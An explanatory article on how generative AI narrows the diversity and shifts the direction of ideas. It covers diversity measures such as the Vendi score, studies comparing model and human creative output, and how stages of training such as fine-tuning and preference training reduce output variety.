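# How biases in generative AI affect the diversity and direction of creative work and innovation

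## What does it mean for a set of ideas to be less diverse or pushed in one direction?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, music or code in response to a request. Writers, designers, engineers and scientists use it to find and develop ideas, and many rely on the same few systems. Researchers in management, psychology and computer science study whether this shared use makes their work more alike, and whether it pushes the work as a whole towards certain kinds of idea.

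A toy-design task shows how work can become more alike. Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and each person submitted one idea. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch later reanalysed the answers in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). Nine people who had used ChatGPT, each working alone, had named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the three researchers' own centre, the Mack Institute, 94% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group shared overlapping concepts, while the ideas people had without it were all unique. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Axios reported in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) that GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, though still far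 less varied than people's.

Each of the nine castles might be a good toy. You can see the repetition only by comparing the answers, so describing it requires terms for sets of ideas as well as for single ideas.

### Models and their training

A generative model is a program that has learned from a large collection of examples, its training data, to produce new items that resemble them. ChatGPT runs on a language model, which handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model repeatedly calculates a probability for each token that could come next and picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Two people who send the same request to the same model therefore draw from the same distribution of answers. Their answers may be worded differently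 but may still contain the same idea.

Developers usually build such a system in two stages. They begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human or automated preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes both stages for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The base model learned mainly from about 6 trillion tokens. Post-training for one version of the assistant used about 2.3 million example answers, about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards on about 105,000 prompts.

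Either stage can leave a model with a narrow range of outputs. When a model gives a few likely answers far more often than the range of good answers warrants, researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Model collapse is a different process, in which models lose rare content because developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models.

### Novelty, diversity and direction

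Researchers commonly call an idea creative when it is both novel and useful. Some also require it to be surprising, as Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do in *IDEAFix*, following Margaret Boden's definition. These are all properties of a single idea, and a researcher can estimate them by showing people one idea at a time. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* when they asked potential customers how novel each product seemed compared with others they had seen.

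Diversity is a property of a set of ideas and depends on how much the ideas differ from one another. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with three products for students: "BookBuddy", an adjustable book holder; the "Adjustable Laptop Riser", which lifts a laptop to a comfortable viewing angle; and the "Hydration Harness", which straps a water bottle to a backpack. The book holder and the laptop riser meet nearly the same need with nearly the same device, so the pair has little diversity, even though each might seem new to a shopper. Replacing either of them with the harness makes the pair more diverse, even if the harness is a familiar product.

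In practice, too, one set of ideas can be more novel than another but less diverse. Carichon and colleagues asked several models for solutions to short design briefs. They scored novelty as an idea's distance from the ideas that unguided prompts had produced, and diversity as the average distance between ideas. Ideas from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight Chinese model, were more novel than those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Grok 4.1 Fast (0.51, against 0.43 to 0.48) but less diverse (0.40, against 0.43 to 0.48).

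An idea pool is all the ideas available to a person, team or crowd before anyone selects from them. Collective diversity is how much works by many people differ from one another. Homogenization means that collective diversity is lower among people who use AI than among people who do not.

The direction of a set of ideas is the kinds of idea it leans towards, which is separate from its diversity. Suppose a company collects 100 product ideas and sorts them into digital products, such as apps, and physical ones, such as lamps. To keep the sums simple, we can treat all the ideas within each group as alike.

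| Pool | Digital | Physical | Chance that two ideas picked at random differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | about 50% |
| B | 90 | 10 | about 18% |
| C | 10 | 90 | about 18% |

Pools B and C are equally diverse but point in opposite directions. A company that moved from C to B after adopting an AI tool would change most of what it might build, but its diversity score would stay the same. Diversity can even rise when ideas are pushed in one direction. If staff used to produce pool C and a model with a strong bias towards software moves them to pool A, the bias has made their ideas more varied.

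Measuring direction also requires someone to name the kinds of ideas beforehand, which measuring diversity does not. A pool split evenly between digital and physical products may still consist almost entirely of expensive ones, and nobody will notice unless they sort by price.

In statistics, a process is biased when its results consistently depart from a reference in one direction. If product teams working alone propose apps half the time and a model proposes them in 90% of its answers, the model is biased in this sense, but it need not harm anyone. In debates about fairness, bias means treating people unjustly because of the group they belong to. A model that makes nearly every engineer in its stories a man is statistically biased and may also be unjust to women. Whether a model is statistically biased always depends on the choice of reference. If 90% of the products in the training data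 were apps, the model that proposes apps would be unbiased relative to its data but heavily biased relative to the teams.

"Diversity" also has two meanings. Friedman and Dieng (2022) note in *The Vendi Score* that other researchers use the word for the representation of socially relevant attributes, such as gender and race, and call variety in general "heterogeneity". Friedman and Dieng use "diversity" for variety in whatever attributes the user chooses to compare, which is the sense that matters for idea pools.

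### Diversity when a team keeps only its best idea

A film studio may consider several hundred plot summaries and develop a few. For work of this sort, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that the average quality of the ideas hardly matters. Most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 good ones. A factory would prefer 100 good units, because it must scrap every bad one, whereas a team loses almost nothing by dropping a bad idea.

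Girotra and colleagues treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. If the draws are independent, the expected quality of the best idea goes up with the number of ideas, with their average quality and with the variance of their quality. (The team must also recognise its best idea when it sees it, and the groups in their experiment were weak at that.)

When all the ideas come from one model, independence is doubtful. A short calculation gives the price of losing it. Let idea quality follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation sd, and let the qualities of any two ideas have the same correlation r, somewhere between 0 and 1. The quality of idea i can then be split into a shared part and a part of its own:

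quality of idea i = m + sd × (√r × S + √(1−r) × Eᵢ)

Here S and all the Eᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), a work of probability theory, uses the same decomposition. S takes one value for the whole pool. If a model has the wrong picture of what students want to buy, for instance, all its ideas for students suffer together. Since S lifts or lowers every idea equally, it has no influence on which idea comes out best, and over many pools it averages to zero. Only the individual parts, shrunk by the factor √(1−r), help the best idea to stand out:

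expected best = m + sd × √(1−r) × E[max of n independent standard normals]

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive such results for any correlation from the independent case. With r = 0, the best of ten ideas lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table from the University of Washington. With r = 0.5, this advantage is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, and falls to 1.09. A tool that raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5 would therefore have to raise average quality by 0.45 standard deviations for the best of ten ideas to be as good on average as before.

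Producing more ideas makes up for the loss only slowly. In the same table, the expected maximum of 39 independent draws is 2.15. Multiplying this by 0.71 gives 1.52, so the best of 39 ideas with a correlation of 0.5 is still expected to be slightly worse than the best of ten independent ones. A model can, however, produce 39 ideas in about a minute.

A less diverse set of ideas can also contain more of the best ones if its average quality is high enough. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4 and asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each product. Purchase intent averaged 40% for the students' ideas and 46% or 49% for GPT-4's, depending on whether the prompt included examples of good ideas. GPT-4's ideas were less diverse, but they made up 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

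A similarity score does not measure r, the correlation between ideas' qualities in the formula, because two ideas may resemble each other closely while one sells and the other does not. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, estimated that the fields they studied held from about one thousand to more than two thousand unique ideas, and found that the ideas least similar to the others were not generally the most valuable. In the formula, diversity helps by spreading bets across the pool, which is no reason to prefer the most unusual idea.

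The discussion so far has considered a single team that keeps one idea. Authors and advertisers also have reason to care about what everyone else produces. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compare ideas to a resource that suffers from congestion. A slogan, for example, is worth less to its owner once several competitors have a similar one, however good it is on its own.

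### Three ways to measure a set

Most measures of diversity for text start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a separate program, the embedding model, calculates it. Terwiesch and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, with texts of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

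cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Negative values are possible but rare in practice. The mean pairwise similarity of a pool is the average over all its pairs, and one minus that average is a measure of diversity.

This average is easy to calculate and explain, but it discards a lot of information. Friedman and Dieng show that it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large pool of equally common, unrelated kinds of ideas, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. Each doubling of the number of kinds raises the average by half as much as the previous doubling.

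Average similarity also doesn't show how the ideas are grouped. A set of ten might contain only two unrelated ideas, each repeated five times. Of its 45 pairs, 20 have similarity 1 and 25 have similarity 0, for an average of 0.44. A set of ten different but partly related ideas would have the same average if every pair had a similarity of 0.44.

Counting distinct ideas is the older approach. A person or program sorts the answers into groups that express the same concept, then counts the groups. The toy study's figure of 94% is based on this kind of sorting. A manager can check the count by reading the ideas. But the count depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as one, and researchers disagree about that threshold. It also ignores how different the groups are from each other and how evenly the ideas are spread among them. For example, 91 copies of one idea plus nine one-off ideas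 count as ten distinct ideas, the same as ten groups of ten. Larger pools tend to produce higher counts, so a fair comparison needs pools of equal size.

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to do without a threshold. They borrowed the principle from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. A wood with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and the number drops towards one as a single species takes over. The Vendi score does the same for any items whose similarity one can calculate. For n ideas, write all the pairwise similarities in a square table K, with 1 for each idea's similarity to itself. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix's total splits up among independent directions. In this case none is negative and they sum to 1, so they behave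 like the shares of different species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two ideas with a similarity of 0.8, the table has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Dividing each entry by 2 gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325, and e^0.325 ≈ 1.38, so the pair counts as about 1.4 effective ideas. Two unrelated ideas would score 2, and two identical ideas would score 1.

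Pools B and C from the digital and physical example both have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so both score 1.38, while the even pool A scores 2. The two pools of ten with the same average similarity of 0.44 now get different scores. The pool with two groups of copies scores 2, and the pool with ten partly related ideas scores 6.

Like the other measures, the Vendi score gives no information about direction. It also doesn't account for quality, so a pool of unrelated nonsense would score highly. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using it alongside a separate measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare and common kinds. The family is modelled on the Hill numbers used in ecology.

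Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures against three components of diversity: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). They assembled collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and arranged them in series of five, varying only one component within each series. They then checked whether each measure put the five collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, the measure researchers use most, did worse than the Vendi score on all three components, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They found graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and then summarises its structure, to be the best overall choice, followed by the Vendi score. No measure responded to only one component, so a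 change in any of these scores is not enough to identify which component changed.

The ranking may not fully apply to product pitches and short stories, because they differ from encyclopaedia sentences. It also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance performed poorly on variety and balance with one model, reasonably on both with another, and well on balance but poorly on variety with a third.

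All these scores are limited by how they represent the ideas being compared, and a measure of wording can move in the opposite direction to a measure of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues asked versions of Olmo 3 for several stories per prompt. One of the finished assistants used more varied language than the base model but told more similar stories. The measure of varied word use rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the assistant, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. To check whether people's ideas looked more diverse only because people write in more varied styles, Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 product ideas and compared the similarities before and after. They also advise using several measures, because each has limits.

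### The need for a comparison group

A similarity of 0.8 means little by itself. One embedding model may give most pairs of English sentences a high score and another a low one. The task matters as well: people who write slogans of at most six words for the same smartphone will repeat one another to some degree without any help from AI. Azad and Baten therefore compare a model's answers with those of unaided people who did the same task, and take a ratio:

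human-relative diversity = (1 − average similarity of model answers) / (1 − average similarity of human answers)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a lower ratio means they are more alike. For smartphone slogans from GPT-5.4, the ratio was 0.18. The reported figures imply an average cosine similarity of about 0.86 among the model's slogans and 0.19 among slogans written by 95 people.

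Even with a good comparison group, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Azad and Baten also asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was below people on both measures, but its ratio was 0.31 using embeddings and 0.72 when they counted how often two answers expressed the same underlying use.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Terwiesch and colleagues used ideas that 50 MBA students had produced in 2021, before language models were widely used, so AI is unlikely to have shaped them. The students had passed a selective admissions process and were taking a product design course. Another group might have set a higher or lower baseline.

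Comparing a model's answers with people's answers measures the model as a source of ideas. To measure homogenization, researchers have to compare the work of people who used a model with the work of similar people who didn't. Users choose among a model's suggestions, rewrite them and add their own ideas, so the range of their finished work may not be as narrow as the range of the model's answers.

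## Do language models repeat themselves and one another?

Even before anyone edits the suggestions, one model may give many users the same idea, and models from different companies may give the same ideas as one another. Overlap between models matters more for a crowd, because people can avoid one model's repetition by using several only if the models tend to suggest different ideas.

### Fifty answers to each query

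Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for both kinds of repetition in answers to real users' requests. They started with WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and chatbots, and selected about 26,000 English queries that have many acceptable answers. They then had each model answer 100 of these queries 50 times each. Their main comparison covered 25 models, and the wider project covered more than 70, including GPT-4o.

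When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average cosine similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated queries scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models sometimes returned identical text.

Repetition is a fault only if other answers would have been as good. For 50 of the queries, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 answers. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and different answers often had similar average ratings. Many queries therefore had no single best answer to justify the repetition.

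Their main example was the request "Write a metaphor involving time". They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map and described them as forming "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver.

### How much of the similarity is real?

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, returned to the time metaphors. They collected 750 new answers, 50 from each of 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of the answers they had collected from 43 open-weight models. Claude Fable 5, another language model, recorded what each answer compared time to.

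A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4%, and a weaver in 13.6%. Other comparisons were rare. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so the "weaver" cluster was a small minority. The map was misleading partly because it had only two dimensions, which in the new data captured just 25% to 41% of the variation among answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

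Even with this correction, the models look little more imaginative. Much of the tail came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. If two people each received one of these answers at random, both would get a river about 72% of the time (0.851 × 0.851). Time was also a favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

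Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they care about the rare ones because these affect the choice of remedy. If the models produced only rivers and weavers, only retraining could add a third comparison. But rare comparisons already appear in response to a plain prompt, so a simpler change might bring them out more often. Jiang and colleagues had tried a different sampling rule, min-p, which excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one. When the answers stayed similar, Jiang and colleagues called for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure tells us little about other methods. In their own tests, rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity.

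Their other main objection is that the threshold of 0.8 looks high only because answers to unrelated queries score so low. Two answers to the same query share a subject, a language and usually a length and a tone, whatever ideas they contain. A fairer reference is the similarity of two answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in the original data by having a language model sort the answers to 15 queries by idea and by grouping the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings.

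| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated queries | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same query scored above 0.8 with min-p, and at least as many did without it. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition remains under the stricter test. The stricter test weakens the evidence that different models repeat one another more than the evidence that single models repeat themselves, because the least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, about the same as pairs with different ideas.

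Even the stricter reference consists of model answers, so if all the models write in a similar style, that style raises the similarity of their different ideas too. Finding out how much of the repetition is peculiar to models would require human answers to the same queries, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. For example, people might also choose the river, a metaphor for time that goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

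A similar gap affects another of the original measures. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 25 models' answers to a query, took the 50 most similar and counted how many models had produced them. They found about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinctive answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 models. The result is therefore closer to distinct models than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what count 25 human writers would produce.

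Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the critique. They now describe two regions that stand out on the map, rather than two primary clusters. They acknowledge that answers to unrelated queries are not a matched baseline, and they present changes to training as one part of a wider approach. They kept the claim that different models produce "strikingly similar outputs" and the warning about long-term risks.

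The measurements themselves are sound. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, consistent with the original result. The time metaphors also show that one idea can dominate many models' answers. We still don't know whether people would have given more varied answers to these queries.

### The same tasks for people and models

Other researchers have given people and models the same tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared 22 models with 102 people. They used three standard tests of creativity:

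- **Alternative uses:** list as many creative uses as possible for an object, such as a fork.
- **Forward flow:** start from a word such as "snow" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before.
- **Divergent association:** name ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

The figures below come from the preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025). Models from one developer may resemble each other because they share data or methods, so the main comparison used one model from each of seven developers: Jamba 1.5 Large, Gemini 1.5, Command R Plus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Phi 3 medium. Wenger and Kenett treated each respondent's list of answers as one text and measured the average embedding distance between respondents. Dividing the models' average by the people's gives the human-relative ratio that Azad and Baten use.

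| Task | Distance between models | Distance between people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.62 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.64 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.81 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and lower on forward flow. But on all three tests, the models resembled one another much more than people resembled one another. Using models from different companies barely increased the variety. On a longer list of objects, the average distance between five Llama models was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between models from different developers.

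Some of the gap on alternative uses may come from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only single-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which roughly halved the gap and raised the ratio of model to human distance to 0.83. The very small p-values in the preprint also overstate the certainty, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model belongs to six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The gap is still large, and it also appears on the divergent association test, where both models and people give ten single words.

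Some of the 102 people Wenger and Kenett recruited online might have used a chatbot, which would probably have made their answers more alike and the gap smaller. The researchers also compared these participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety in both groups.

The models' answers became more varied at higher temperatures but soon turned into gibberish, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. All three tests involve lists of words or short phrases, which are very different from a finished story or design.

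Azad and Baten included longer work. Their human samples covered three tasks. For stories, they took 87 responses by Reddit users to three writing prompts, one of which asked for a horror story of at most 100 words. For unusual uses of objects, they reused 3,047 ideas from 109 people in an earlier study. For smartphone slogans, they ran a new study that gave each participant three minutes to write at least three slogans. The new slogans have the advantage of being unlikely to appear in any model's training data.

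They kept duplicate answers because people's repetition is part of the baseline. They then repeatedly drew equally large random samples of human and model answers and averaged the results. When participants had given several answers each, they picked a person first and then one of that person's answers, so that the most prolific participants would not dominate.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below the human level on all three tasks. On stories, their ratios were 0.37, 0.49 and 0.45. Comparing plot summaries instead of the full text raised the ratios to between 0.51 and 0.59, so some of the sameness was in the prose, but much of it was in the plots.

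The gap looks smallest in the count of repeated uses for objects, where GPT-5.4 had a ratio of 0.87 and Gemini 0.94. But when people seldom repeat one another, a ratio near 1 can still mean that a model repeats itself much more than people do. Suppose two people name the same use 2% of the time and differ 98% of the time. At a ratio of 0.94, two model answers would differ about 92% of the time and match about 8% of the time, four times as often as two people's answers.

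Azad and Baten also estimate what this crowding costs a user. They rescale similarity so that identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones 0.5, and call the model's excess over people Δ. If X other people use the same model, the share of an idea's distinctiveness that its owner loses is:

share lost = 1 − exp(−X × Δ)

Δ is 0.331 for GPT-5.4's slogans, which gives a loss of 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. The formula treats Δ as the chance that another user's slogan makes yours redundant. But Δ is an embedding score, and two slogans can be close in meaning without customers confusing them. The percentages illustrate how crowding grows with the number of users, but I would not read them as forecasts.

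### Product ideas from different models

In the product study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas for student products drew higher purchase intent than the students' own ideas. More persuasive wording does not seem to be the reason, because when a model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, purchase intent rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

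Potential customers rated GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students'. Average novelty was 41% for the students' ideas, 37% for GPT-4's ideas without examples in the prompt, and 36% with them. The difference in diversity was much larger, with an average similarity of 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 or 0.43 among GPT-4's. Between 80% and 90% of this gap remained after a model had rephrased all the ideas, so it came mostly from their content rather than their wording.

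The ideas GPT-4 missed were often ones few people wanted. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the lower its purchase intent. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. Most of the novel but unpopular ideas came from the students, and most of the popular but familiar ones came from GPT-4. In this case, then, the lost variety may not have mattered much for a company that wants one good product.

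Terwiesch and colleagues also found less diversity in AI ideas in data from three other research teams, but the gap varied widely. On an alternative-uses test, GPT-3's ideas had a similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.17 for people's. When the task was to find problems that a circular economy could solve, similarity was 0.45 to 0.64 with GPT-4 and 0.25 without it.

They then repeated the product task with other models. The table lists the models in order of release and shows the diversity (one minus average similarity) of 100 ideas from each.

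| Model | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (no examples) | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| Students | 2021 | 0.773 |

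Most later models produced more varied ideas than the first GPT-4, but diversity did not rise steadily. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest, had the lowest diversity score because it kept proposing desk organisers. The choice of model affected diversity much more than temperature did. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased its score only from 0.618 to 0.679.

More recent models do not clearly continue the upward trend. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a set of models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its average similarity matched the level that Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. Azad and Baten found that the newest of their three models, GPT-5.4, wrote the least varied stories. A newer model may be more varied on a particular task, but release date does not reliably predict variety.

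### Mixing models and asking for more ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The mixture scored 0.763, not significantly below the students' 0.773 and only slightly above the 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Mixing may therefore be useful mainly because a team does not need to know in advance which model produces the most varied ideas.

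These scores imply that two ideas from different vendors were roughly as far apart as two ideas from the students. About 24% of the pairs in the mixture come from the same model, and the four models average about 0.74 on their own. For the whole mixture to reach 0.763, pairs from different vendors must average about 0.77.

This seems to contradict Wenger and Kenett, who found models from different companies to be very similar. The tasks and embedding models differed, but I suspect that how the researchers asked for ideas matters too. Terwiesch and colleagues requested 100 ideas at a time and sampled from 20 such lists per model. In a long list, a model soon uses up its most likely ideas and moves on to less likely ones. Jiang and colleagues generated each answer separately, so a model could repeat its most likely idea every time. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for just one idea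 per session, diversity fell sharply. Many users each asking for one idea is closer to those single-idea sessions than to a long list.

Drawing more answers from the same distribution leaves the average similarity between pairs about the same, but it increases what researchers call coverage, the range of different kinds of idea in the pool. On a map that Terwiesch and colleagues divided into 35 squares, 200 student ideas occupied 20 squares and 200 GPT-4 ideas occupied 16. When they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, coverage kept growing without levelling off and came close to the human level. Some regions that people had explored remained hard for the AI to reach.

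Both results can occur together. If a model proposes a certain kind of product once in 200 answers, and the answers are independent, a pool of 100 answers has a 39% chance of containing it and a pool of 1,000 has a 99% chance. If the model proposes it only once in 10,000 answers, even the larger pool has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

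## What in a model's training narrows its output?

Training determines which ideas a model proposes often and which almost never. Each stage can reduce variety in a different way, from the initial training on a huge collection of text (pretraining) to later training on example answers, preferences and rewards. Researchers disagree about which stage reduces variety most.

### Pretraining on uneven text

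Pretraining penalizes the model for each token in the training text by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of the metaphors for time in the training data involve a river, an ideal base model will use a river in 60% of its own metaphors for time.

Pretraining reproduces the imbalance in its sources, but it has no built-in tendency to exaggerate common ideas. An idea that appears on a million web pages has far more influence than one in a single book, regardless of which idea is better.

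In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how often each US state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, and asked models to name a state. The models kept answering California and Texas. When asked instead for a list of states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to the shares in RedPajama. The model could still describe a broad, uneven distribution, so uneven pretraining data cannot explain why its ordinary answers covered only a small part of it.

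### Fine-tuning on example answers

Fine-tuning usually applies the same penalty to a smaller set of chosen answers, so the model learns the range of those answers too. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether fine-tuning itself narrows output. They measured how often two answers from a model match and divided that by how often two answers from people match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

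Skobelev and colleagues tested four small assistants on three large social surveys, and three of the four started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real survey responses, all four came close to 1. The researchers then used people's solutions to programming problems and scored how similar the programs' structures were. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

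Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in diversity between a model and its training examples cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the examples' distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A model trained on few examples can end up too narrow or too varied, but one that has learned its examples well must have roughly their diversity. Training on varied human answers can therefore widen a narrow assistant's output, just as training on uniform answers can narrow the output of a varied base model.

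### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the loss stage by stage because Olmo 3's developers had released the model at each point in its training. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before answering. Its example answers came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
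- **RL-Zero** skipped the example answers and preferences. Its developers applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers and calculated the average embedding distance between them, excluding any written reasoning. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

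| Line | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of the variety in its output when it learned from its two teacher models. Instruct kept more at that stage but lost much of it in preference training, and the two model lines ended with similar levels of variety. Broader training examples seem to have delayed the loss rather than prevented it.

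As in the Olmo 3 stories mentioned earlier, the wording on most tasks stayed at least as varied as the base model's, but the effective number of different answers among the 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and for stories from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet when another language model compared individual stories, it preferred those from both finished assistants to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

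Reinforcement learning can greatly reduce diversity when the reward matches the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The 93% for RL-Zero is not evidence against this, because none of the RL-Zero models received a reward for creative writing. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better.

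The comparison between Think and Instruct doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and Instruct's examples raised it to 62%, so the "−38" in the table is the net result of both steps. Instruct's examples also left out the reasoning and included calls to external software, so the number of teachers wasn't the only difference. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune several models from the same base on the same prompts, changing only how many teachers wrote the answers.

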